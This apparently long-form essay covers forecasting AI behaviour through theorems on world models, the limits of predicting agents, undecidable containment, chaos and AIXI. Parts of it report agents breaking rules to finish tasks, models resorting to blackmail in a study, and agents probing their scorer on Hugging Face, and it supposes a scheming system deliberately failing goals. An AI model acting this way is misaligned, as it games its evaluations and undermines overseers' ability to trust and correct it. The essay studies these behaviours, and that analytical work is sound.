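The evidence supports a conditional version of Goal Pursuit. If developers train a capable agent to complete tasks and give it a task it can't finish within the rules, it may well seek information, access or more time to run, sometimes in ways it recognises as forbidden. How often it does so depends on the model and its instructions, and ranged from 0% to about 95% in Palisade's test alone. It is therefore much safer to forecast that many agents will pursue these subgoals than to forecast any particular rate.

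There is much less evidence that current models value survival for its own sake. The blackmail study is the best candidate for such evidence, but Anthropic's explanation allows that the models may have reasoned badly or suspected they were being tested.

Nothing so far establishes Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and Thorstad is right that an agent willing to cheat on a test need not be willing to disempower humanity. But the same experiments are poor evidence that agents would refuse to, because none of them offered the opportunity. The tasks in which agents respected limits also had an end. A maths quiz is over when the model submits its answers, and staying on no longer helps it with the task. An agent told to increase a company's profits for as long as possible would never reach that point.

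## What competent behaviour reveals about an agent's model of the world

To carry out a long plan, an agent needs to know what its actions will lead to. Several theorems imply that a capable agent, whatever its design, must therefore contain a world model, an internal representation from which a system can predict the effects of actions. Unlike the forecasts about subgoals, this forecast does not depend on the agent having a goal of its own.

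### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that keeps some outcome steady. In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that building a regulator requires a model of the system, which engineers had until then treated as optional. They concluded that a brain must also model its environment to regulate survival successfully and efficiently.

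In the good regulator theorem, a disturbance puts a system in some state, a regulator responds, and the state and response together produce an outcome. The forum post *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives the example of a thermostat responding to random changes in the outside temperature. A regulator is best if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. If a regulator responds to the same state in different ways and gets different outcomes, it could make the outcome more predictable by always giving one of those responses. If the different responses lead to the same outcome, varying them serves no purpose. So the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way.

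Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its responses correspond to the system's states. But Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that this correspondence can be trivial. A brick that holds a door open in any wind is a perfect regulator with only one response, yet it counts as a model of the wind.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth calls the claim that a good regulator must model its system "simply false" if modelling has its usual sense of working out a system's variables and structure from information about them. The theorem shows only that the regulator behaves as if it had first worked out the system's state and then chosen a response. Wentworth gives a modified theorem with a condition under which the best minimal regulator must build an internal model.

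Others have rescued the idea in different ways. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model, but the model can be trivial, so the brick still qualifies. Control engineers use the internal model principle, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) describes as the rigorous counterpart of the slogan. Under suitable conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. For example, a controller that cancels a regular vibration must contain something that oscillates at the same frequency.

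The brick needs no knowledge because it has one task and never faces a change that would require a different response. Newer theorems apply to agents that must succeed in many different circumstances.

### Agents that adapt to changes in their environment

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment whose variables affect one another. An experimenter can change the environment by fixing a variable, shifting its value, or choosing at random between several such changes. The agent knows which change the experimenter has made and must choose well without further practice. One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment, and who can't experiment on them.

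If the agent makes the best choice after every such change, its choices determine which variables affect which, and with what probabilities. This covers every variable that influences the agent's utility, including those it cannot observe. The proof has three main assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that its utility depends on.
- No single decision is best in every possible environment.
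- Whoever extracts the model already knows the agent's utility function.

The theorem also has exceptions, but they require such finely tuned probabilities that they would almost never occur.

To extract the model, the experimenter looks for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a delivery robot can fit wet-weather or dry-weather tyres, and scores 1 if they suit the road and 0 if they don't. We want to find *p*, the probability that the road is wet when a street sprinkler is on. We tell the robot that we will turn on the sprinkler with probability *q* and otherwise dry the road. The road will then be wet with probability *qp*, so the robot should fit wet-weather tyres if *qp* is above 0.5. If it switches to them when we raise *q* to 0.625, then *p* = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

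We can repeat this with the sprinkler forced off. If the probability of a wet road is then only 0.2, the sprinkler must affect the road. We could not have learned which causes which from a correlation between sprinklers and wet roads.

Real agents make mistakes. If the robot's choices can yield up to 0.05 less expected utility than the best choice, it might switch anywhere between *q* = 0.594 and *q* = 0.656, so our estimate of *p* could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. If they can yield up to 0.1 less, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. Richens and Everitt prove that the error in the extracted model grows in proportion to this loss while the loss is small, although weak causal links may be impossible to detect. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal choices.

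The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment fits an agent that labels photographs, but not one that steers a car or runs a business. Richens and Everitt expect their theorems to hold without this assumption too.

### Agents that reach many multi-step goals

A later theorem does cover agents that change their environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, assume an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probability that a given action takes it from one state to another never changes. A world model is then a list of approximate values for these probabilities.

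The agent receives goals as instructions, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent is competent up to depth *n* with failure rate *δ* if its chance of achieving each goal up to that depth is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues do not assume that the agent has consistent preferences, so their result avoids the dispute over the coherence argument.

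Their procedure asks the agent to choose between two bets. Suppose a door opens 30% of the time when a robot pushes it. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- step left first, then have the door open at most *r* times in ten pushes;
- step right first, then have it open more than *r* times in ten pushes.

The door has a 38% chance of opening at most twice and a 65% chance of opening at most three times, so the best robot steps right when *r* is 2 and left when *r* is 3. From these first steps alone, we can infer that three openings is the typical result and estimate the probability that a push opens the door at about 3/10. More pushes could make the estimate more precise.

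If the true probability of a transition is *P*, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

For a transition with a probability of 0.3, this gives the following limits:

| Goal depth | Agent at least 90% as successful as the best possible | Agent at least 10% as successful |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

An agent that usually fails at very long goals can reveal as much about its environment as one that usually succeeds at shorter goals. The limits on error are much less informative for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, an agent of depth 101 with a failure rate of 10% could misjudge that probability by almost 0.005, nearly five times the true figure. An agent could therefore be very competent by this definition and still badly misjudge the chance of a rare disaster.

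Agents that care only about the next step need no world model. To open a door on the next step, a robot only has to know which action is most likely to open it, not the probability that it will. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one, reveal nothing about these probabilities.

They also tested a simplified procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The procedure still estimated the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was small, with only 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to estimate.

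### How much understanding the theorem requires

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and can see the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but for agents that act at random, the failure rate must be below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always does at least half as well as the best possible agent, even though its choices reveal nothing about its model of the world.

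The extension still holds in a world where every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no deadline. Once the agent has chosen a bet, it can wander at random until it happens to reach the door and push it the required number of times. It may achieve the goal without being able to tell. It only needs to know the probability that the door opens and enough arithmetic to compare the bets. Cifuentes points out that the theorem might fail if speed mattered. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent in this world could also be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying states.

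The theorem is therefore evidence that the agent has information about its environment, and weaker evidence that it uses that information to plan. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but present their result as a reply to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need explicit internal representations. Brooks could accept much of the result, because showing that someone could reconstruct the probabilities from an agent's choices doesn't show that the agent represents them explicitly.

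Some evidence of representations comes from looking inside networks. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment by Li and colleagues on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model had developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match. This result is stronger evidence that a system uses what it represents, but it comes from one small domain.

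### Why past behaviour does not settle future behaviour

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even if a competent agent contains a world model, its past behaviour may reveal little about that model or about what the agent will do in a new environment. They adopt Dennett's intentional stance, treating an AI system as if it had beliefs and a goal, and represent its beliefs as a causal model. They assume that the AI maximises expected utility according to this model and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where people have observed it.

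In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and tries to maximise recoveries. Patients fall into five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the observer can see. Each patient's blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Recovers with A | Recovers with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | Level 0 | No | Yes |
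| 3 | Level 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Level 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Level 0 | No | No |

Treatment A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the AI prescribes B. Suppose it then has to treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that both fit everything in the table but make different predictions for these patients. In one, A would work for 20% and B for 80%, so the AI would still choose B. In the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%, so it would switch to A. The AI's past behaviour doesn't show which model it has.

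The observer can still put bounds on how strongly the AI could prefer either treatment. Types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients, already have blood pressure at level 1. All of them recover with B and half recover with A, which adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to B's expected advantage. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond at level 1. The AI might believe that B would cure all of them and A none, or the reverse, which could add or subtract 0.6. The AI's estimate of B's advantage is therefore between −0.4 and 0.8. Because this range includes positive and negative numbers, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

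With different data, the AI's choice would be predictable. If 80% of patients already had blood pressure at level 1, and B's recovery rate among them was still 50 percentage points higher, B's advantage would be at least 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the AI would choose B under any model that fits the data. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this test for changes that fix known variables at known values. If the test can't rule out a decision, some model that fits the data makes that decision the better one.

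The table below gives their lower bounds on each treatment's advantage over the other under different assumptions. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's bound is above 0.

| What the observer assumes | Lowest advantage of B | Lowest advantage of A |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs match the observed data exactly | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The AI's probabilities may be slightly wrong (total discrepancy up to 0.1) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
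| The AI pursues a proxy that it achieves in at least 90% of recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| In an older population, 90% have blood pressure at level 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Blood pressure works differently, but nobody knows how | −1 | −1 |

A bound of −1 means that the observer learns nothing from the observations, since recovery rates can't differ by more than 100 percentage points. The bounds also fall to −1 if the observer knows nothing about how the AI's real goal relates to recovery. An AI that ignores small differences is also harder to predict. In the case where B's advantage was at least 0.2, an AI that responded only to differences above 0.3 might still choose A.

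Observing the AI in several environments can narrow the range, as can knowing something about the causal structure that its model must respect. Some beliefs stay hidden even then. Under one definition, a decision is fair if the patient would have done equally well as a member of another ethnic group. Bellot and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the AI's behaviour can never establish whether it believes this about a patient.

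Their result is consistent with Richens and Everitt's proof that an agent's choices reveal its causal model, because that proof assumes an observer who knows what the agent would do after every possible change to the environment. The medical AI's observer has seen it in only one environment. The obstacle is therefore missing information, not undecidability, which means that no general procedure can answer certain questions. Testing an AI after every possible change would supply the missing information, but it would leave no new environment in which to predict the AI's behaviour.

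### What the theorems predict about advanced AI

The theorems support the forecast that an AI system able to achieve many long goals in some environment will have detailed information about how that environment works. This rules out a system that is competent at long tasks but has learned only shallow tricks. The forecast is fairly safe, partly because most people would expect a competent agent to know its surroundings. The mathematics adds a link between how accurate that knowledge must be and how long the goals are.

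The range of goals matters as much as their length. An agent that reliably runs a warehouse must have information about the transitions that its tasks depend on, but it does not need to know how its owners would react if it disobeyed them. It becomes much more likely to learn how they would react if developers train it for a wide range of tasks that involve people. An agent may also look for information that its model lacks, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did when they tried to find out how their scorer worked.

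Richens and colleagues use the same theorem to predict that no amount of training can guarantee success at long tasks in environments too complex or unpredictable for anyone to learn an accurate model of them. An agent in such an environment would have to keep learning as it acted, and could learn only as fast as the world responded. It could still succeed at tasks that avoid the unpredictable parts.

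They also hope that people could extract a world model from a capable AI system and use it to check whether the system's plans are safe. The extracted model should become more accurate as the system becomes more capable, which is when people would need it most. But the procedure assumes that the system does its best at every goal it receives. A scheming system could deliberately fail at some of them, and the extracted model would then be wrong where it mattered.

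An accurate world model is equally useful for curing patients and for poisoning them, so finding one inside an AI system does little to help us predict the system's goal. Richens and colleagues compare three calculations that relate an agent's behaviour, goal and world model. Planning works out behaviour from a goal and a world model. Inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal from behaviour and a world model. Their own procedure works out the world model from behaviour and a goal.

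An observer who sees only the behaviour can't complete any of these calculations. If the medical AI switches to treatment A for patients on the second drug, it may want them to recover and believe that A now works better, or it may believe that B works better and want something other than their recovery.

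## What mathematics and physics put out of reach

An observer who could read an AI system's entire program would know far more than one who could only watch its behaviour, but some questions about programs have no general method of solution. Several researchers have concluded that nobody could predict or contain a superintelligence. These limits restrict the forecaster, whereas physical limits on what an AI system can do help the forecaster, because each one is itself a coarse forecast. For example, if nothing can send a message faster than light, no AI system will, whatever its goal or intelligence.

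### No test catches every harmful program

Some programs finish and others run for ever. The halting problem is to work out, for any program and any input, which will happen. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can solve it in every case. Suppose someone had written a checker that could. We could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker predicts that the program will finish, the program runs for ever, and if the checker predicts that it will run for ever, it finishes. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

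*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) extends the result to harmful programs. It describes a program that runs another program, T, in isolation from the world and then harms people, so it does harm if and only if T finishes. A perfect test for harmful programs would therefore show whether T finishes. Since T could be any program, the test would solve the halting problem, so no such test exists.

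For example, T might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. To know whether the combined program is dangerous, you would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have worked on since 1742.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, is more general. If a property concerns what a program computes, and only some programs have it, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover how a program is written, such as whether it has more than 100 lines. It also doesn't apply directly to harm, which depends on the world as well as on the program. The same command to open a valve may be harmless in one factory and deadly in another. Alfonseca and his co-authors avoid this difficulty by assuming the program contains an explicit instruction to harm people.

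### Why a particular program may still be predictable

These theorems are about procedures that must work for every program, but a forecaster usually cares about one program. *Response to "Superintelligence cannot be contained"* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies catastrophic risks, says the argument fails for this reason. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, point out that no general method can decide whether a program will behave like a calculator, yet people build reliable calculators.

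Busy beavers, one of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples, illustrate the point. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes the most marks possible for its size before it stops. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the record for programs with five internal states was 4,098 marks in 47,176,870 steps, set in 1989. About 40 other programs might still have beaten it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that none does. Its members used methods that worked on large groups of programs and wrote separate proofs for the hardest ones.

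Alfonseca and his co-authors expected an objection like this and replied that studying restricted classes of program doesn't help, because a superintelligence would have to be able to run any program. CSER answers that a system that can run any program won't necessarily run arbitrary ones. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program too, but we don't conclude that people are unpredictable in principle. Developers could also build a system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this would be easy, since language models with external memory can already carry out any computation. The two put the burden of proof on whoever claims that a system is safe. That is reasonable to ask of a developer, but the theorem still isn't evidence that a particular system is dangerous or unpredictable.

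In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) look for a class of AI systems that people could check. If a system always finishes running and its inputs have a fixed length, people could in principle try every input and judge every output. This is impossible in practice, because even a 300-bit input (about 37 characters of text) has around 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values.

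Their more practical proposal is a filter that checks each output as it is produced and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless one. This guarantees that every output is acceptable without anyone having to predict what the system will try to do. But someone has to write a filter that recognises harm, which Melo and colleagues regard as the main problem. Also, a language model run in a loop as an agent may never finish, and a filter designed for single outputs may miss harm that builds up over many of them. Limiting the number of steps ensures that the agent stops, but the filter could still miss accumulated harm.

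In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that a self-modifying system might turn into something nobody has checked. He proves that, under certain conditions, no procedure can decide for every program whether its next self-modification will preserve a safety property. He concludes that a procedure can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

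This conclusion goes further than the proof supports. Suppose a heating program rewrites itself every night to control newly built rooms, but never changes its last step, which lowers any setting above 25 degrees to 25. Its behaviour keeps changing, but we can prove that it will never set a room to 30 degrees. Gumbau Mezquita could answer that such a program isn't general, because he reserves that word for systems that can modify themselves without restriction. His result would then show only that no procedure can always guarantee what a system will turn into if it could turn into anything.

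Undecidability also rules out only methods that are always correct, while most forecasts are probabilities. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a separate argument that does apply to a single system. They assume that an intelligent agent can't be certain what it will decide until it has weighed the reasons. They conclude that no simple procedure can predict with certainty whether the agent would do harm, because the agent could run the procedure on itself and know its decision before weighing the reasons.

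They concede that the argument fails for probabilistic predictions, since people are often fairly sure what they will decide. Someone can be confident, without thinking it through, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. They still doubt that anyone could make reliable probabilistic forecasts about a superior intelligence, partly because of the good regulator theorem. That theorem is a weak reason for doubt, because even a brick that holds a door open satisfies it.

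### Processes with no shortcut

A forecaster might know exactly how a system works but have no quick way to calculate what it will do. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if, as with some of the cellular automata described earlier, there is no shortcut to calculating its later states. He suggested that such processes are why complex systems in nature are so hard to model. A forecaster could still run a copy of the process on a faster computer. But a copy of an AI system would need the same inputs as the original, and nobody can copy the world that supplies them.

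In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for predictable large-scale behaviour in the 256 simplest automata, which are rows of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They grouped the cells into blocks, described each block more coarsely, and looked for a rule that would predict the blocks without tracking individual cells. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 automata, and don't know whether the other 16 have no such rule or their computers were too slow to find one.

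The cellular automaton rule 146 produces patterns that seem random. Suppose we group its cells into blocks of three and call a block black only if all three cells are black. A block will then be black three steps from now only if it and both neighbouring blocks are black now. A run of black blocks therefore loses one block from each end every three steps. We can predict that a run of 101 black blocks will disappear after 51 rounds of three steps, or 153 steps, without calculating what any single cell does.

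But nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Of the 256 rules, Israeli and Goldenfeld knew only rule 110 to be irreducible, which can carry out any computation. The simplest coarse prediction they found for rule 110 was that the pattern white-black-white-black-white never appears after the start. This gives almost no information about what the rule will compute. They also describe an artificial system that combines rule 110 with a simple rule that runs independently of it, which shows that irreducible systems can have less trivial predictable features.

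Coarse forecasts about AI have a similar requirement. A forecaster can use the resources each side has now to predict which side will control more next year only if the outcome doesn't depend on omitted details, such as a single software flaw. Israeli and Goldenfeld could check this for their automata because they knew the exact rules, but they still had to find suitable groupings by trial and error.

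Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem and irreducibility to support his argument that nobody could predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. He adds that a system less capable than people could also be unpredictable, because it might search among options they rarely consider. He concludes that completely safe AI will always be impossible.

Yet Yampolskiy accepts that people can usually predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour. Safety depends on results, so a system can take unpredictable steps and still be safe, but those steps make it harder to rule out every bad result. His conclusion is most plausible as a claim about certainty. He thinks people can still make AI safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

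### What no intelligence will do

Yampolskiy quotes an argument against unpredictability based on how well people know some domains. Chemists understand reactions well enough to expect that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent would fail to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. This forecast requires no knowledge of the agent's goal, skill or design, but the chemistry must be right, and the forecaster must describe the limit carefully because a nuclear reaction can turn one element into another. Yampolskiy also quotes the opposing argument that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated what the twentieth century could do, and that we may not be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

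Some physical limits are precise but very far from anything engineers can build. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer running on one watt can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per second. This limit applies to every future computer that erases information at that temperature, but it is little help in predicting what an AI system will accomplish.

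Chaos can impose limits much closer to everyday concerns. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out that a superintelligence may have little advantage over people at a task, either because people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that nobody can do it well. They argue that predicting a chaotic system is often that hard, because small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially.

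A simple rule shows how this happens. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole number before the decimal point, and repeat. Suppose the true starting value is 0.1234, but a forecaster measures it as 0.1235. The error of 0.0001 doubles at each step:

| Steps | True value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1234 | 0.1235 |
| 5 | 0.9488 | 0.9520 |
| 10 | 0.3616 | 0.4640 |
| 12 | 0.4464 | 0.8560 |

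After 12 steps the forecast is useless, although the forecaster knew the rule exactly and applied it without mistakes. A measurement 1,000 times as precise would add only about ten useful steps, since ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, and one a million times as precise would add about 20. Predicting the value after 365 steps to within 0.1 would require an initial error so small that it has more than 100 zeros after the decimal point.

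The long-run statistics are easy to predict, however. From almost any starting value, the results will average 0.5 and will be above 0.5 about half the time. Similarly, the path of a gas molecule like those in the earlier example becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, as *Prediction* (2010) explains, but the share of molecules in each half of the box hardly changes.

Weather forecasts face the same difficulty. Heninger and Johnson report that after about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than guesses based on the local historical climate. Better instruments would help up to a point, but quantum physics rules out perfect measurements, and chaos can amplify even atomic-scale uncertainty until it affects events people can see. One can therefore forecast that no AI system will reliably predict whether it will rain in London at noon on a given day next year, unless it can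 control the weather.

Long-run statistics are not always predictable either. In some systems, they change chaotically. In others, several long-run patterns are possible, and the starting conditions determine which one appears. Heninger and Johnson note that a few regularities can survive even then, and that a superintelligence might find some that people have missed. But it could not recover the information that chaos has made unpredictable.

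They think this probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, so a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over long periods. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, but whether the whole brain does is an open question.

### Controlling what nobody can predict

An agent doesn't always have to predict a system to get the result it wants. Suppose you balance a broom upright on your hand, and its lean doubles every fifth of a second if you keep your hand still. If it starts a tenth of a degree off vertical, it will fall within about two seconds, and you may be unable to tell in which direction. But suppose you measure the lean every fifth of a second, with an error of at most a tenth of a degree, and move your hand to cancel the lean you expect by the next measurement. The remaining lean will never exceed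 two tenths of a degree. You could keep the broom up for an hour without ever being able to predict where it would be two seconds later if you stopped moving your hand.

Physics also limits control. However intelligent a controller is, it needs sensors and enough force to correct errors, and it must measure and respond faster than the errors grow. If the controller balancing the broom were on the Moon, radio signals would take about 2.6 seconds to make the round trip. The broom's lean would double 13 times before a correction arrived, so an initial lean of a tenth of a degree would be more than enough to bring it down.

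An agent can also replace an unpredictable system with a simpler one. A farmer who can't predict hail can build a greenhouse. A jailer can predict where a prisoner will be tomorrow without predicting what the prisoner will be thinking. So if human behaviour is chaotic, the chaos would protect people better against subtle, long-range manipulation than against force. An opponent can also defeat people without foreseeing their choices, just as a strong chess program beats beginners whose next blunder it can't predict.

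Bostrom, in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, expected superintelligences to have "a great ability to make the world conform to their values and desires". He inferred that someone who knew those values could predict roughly how the world would end up. If he is right, an agent's control could make the future easier to forecast than it would be without the agent. But such a forecast still requires knowing the agent's goal, and it assumes that no rival is steering events in another direction.

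### The best possible agent

Limits on particular tasks leave open how well an agent could do across all tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI researchers, proposed a measure that covers every task a computer could simulate. An environment μ includes both the way a world responds to an agent and the rewards it gives. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect there. The agent's score is

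Score(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum covers all computable environments. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for more. Suppose there were only three environments, with lengths of 2, 3 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A specialist that earned 1 in the first and nothing in the others would score 0.25. A generalist that earned 0.4 in the first and 0.9 in each of the others would score 0.325, so it would count as more intelligent.

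Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, with the same preference for short programs. It rules out those that conflict with its observations, then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward across the rest. Suppose two programs remain, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter one gets eight times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9. If going left gives a reward of 1 under the shorter program, going right gives 20 under the longer one, and each gives nothing otherwise, the expected rewards are 0.89 for left and 2.22 for right. AIXI goes right, even though the shorter program is more probable. It explores for the same reason, whenever it expects the information to lead to enough reward later.

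AIXI is optimal on average, but not in every environment. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, that no other agent has a higher expected reward under these weights, though a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests. Under the same theory, no other prediction method learns with fewer errors than AIXI's, averaged over computable environments.

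No computer can run AIXI, because of the halting problem. To weigh the possible environments exactly, AIXI would need to know what every program will output. But when a program has run for a long time without printing anything, no general procedure can tell whether it ever will. So the theorem that prevents a forecaster from checking every program also prevents anyone from building the ideal agent. Programmers can write algorithms that come closer to AIXI with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains.

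The measure also depends on the programming language used to determine program length. Switching languages can change a program's length by up to some fixed number of bits, and a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Theorists often ignore this because the fixed number stops mattering in the limit, but Genewein and his co-authors say it may matter in practice. They also mention the objection that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to work in ours. AIXI considers only computable environments and isn't itself computable, so it can't represent itself as part of its environment. Other researchers have extended the theory to address this.

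### From a general limit to a particular ability

Genewein and colleagues define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that does better than large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. Their example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would therefore, by definition, outperform a large research organisation. Substantive forecasts are about whether and when such a system will exist, and what it could do that no such organisation can.

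AIXI sets an upper limit on what any such system could achieve. Forecasters can also work upward from today's systems by extending current trends. Genewein and his co-authors estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on computing 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms 3 times. Together these multiply effective computing power by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10, so a decade of such growth would multiply it by 10 billion. Ability would also grow 10 billion times if it rose in proportion to computing power, but if each equal gain in ability took ten times as much computing power as the last, the decade would bring only ten such gains. They consider both possibilities and anything in between, and say that a definitive answer is impossible.

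They think AI is unlikely to stop improving near the human level, but insist that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. The limits they list include the speed of light, imprecise measurements, the time that experiments and construction take, and problems that no algorithm can solve efficiently in every case. They warn that even with these limits in mind, it is hard to predict whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity.

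Computational limits are hard to apply because they often concern the worst case. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without examining all of the roughly 10⁴⁴ possible positions. A forecaster who concluded that superhuman chess was impossible because no computer could examine them all would have been wrong.

Predicting a cure for ageing would depend mostly on facts about biology, such as how many kinds of damage a treatment would have to repair. The time that experiments take supports a narrower forecast. To show that a drug adds 20 years to people's lives, a superintelligence would have to wait and see how long they live, unless it found an earlier sign that reliably predicts survival or could simulate the human body accurately enough to replace the trial.

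## How forecasts drawn from theory have fared

People have made forecasts from theories of intelligence since at least the 1990s, so some are old enough to check. Few forecasters wrote in a form that is easy to grade, and some of the disagreement about how accurate they were is over what they predicted.

### The dispute over method

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky began debating whether an AI system would suddenly improve itself until it far surpassed everything else. Much of the 741-page book that collects their debate is about how anyone can forecast an event that has no precedent.

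Hanson wanted forecasters to test their ideas on familiar cases before applying them to unfamiliar ones. MinibearRex (2012), in *Seq Rerun: Test Near, Apply Far*, summarised his advice as avoiding new abstractions that apply only to distant things. An abstraction is a general concept, such as economic growth, that lets a forecaster treat different cases alike. Economists can check claims about growth against centuries of farming and industry. But nobody had watched an AI system redesign itself, so a concept invented to describe that event had no track record.

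Hanson later repeated the advice in *Vet Abstractions*, where he called the use of untested abstractions his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. He warned that people may be proud of understanding a difficult concept and writing coherently with it, but that this is no reason to trust the concept. He suggested collecting examples and checking which of the concept's claims hold for them. The idea that the more skilled player wins would pass this test in ordinary chess but fail it in the attack on KataGo.

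One reader objected that scientists tested some of the best theories on distant things first. Astronomers checked Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity against the movements of the planets before engineers applied them closer to home. This is a fair correction to Hanson's wording, but his main point still holds because astronomers could observe the planets.

Forecasters often distinguish an outside view, which looks at how similar cases turned out, from an inside view, which reasons from the causes at work in the case at hand. Yudkowsky defended what he called the "weak inside view", in which the forecaster looks for the most extreme changes in the underlying causes and describes their consequences loosely, without dates or quantities. For example, one might predict that minds able to redesign themselves will improve differently from minds that can't, but not when this will begin or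 how fast it will go.

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky argued that the outside view can't settle such questions, because people disagree about which cases are similar. One critic had classed belief in the Singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had a success rate of 0%. That comparison suggests that the Singularity will never happen. Hanson compared the Singularity with the few occasions when growth had suddenly sped up, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, which would make another jump quite plausible. Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis".

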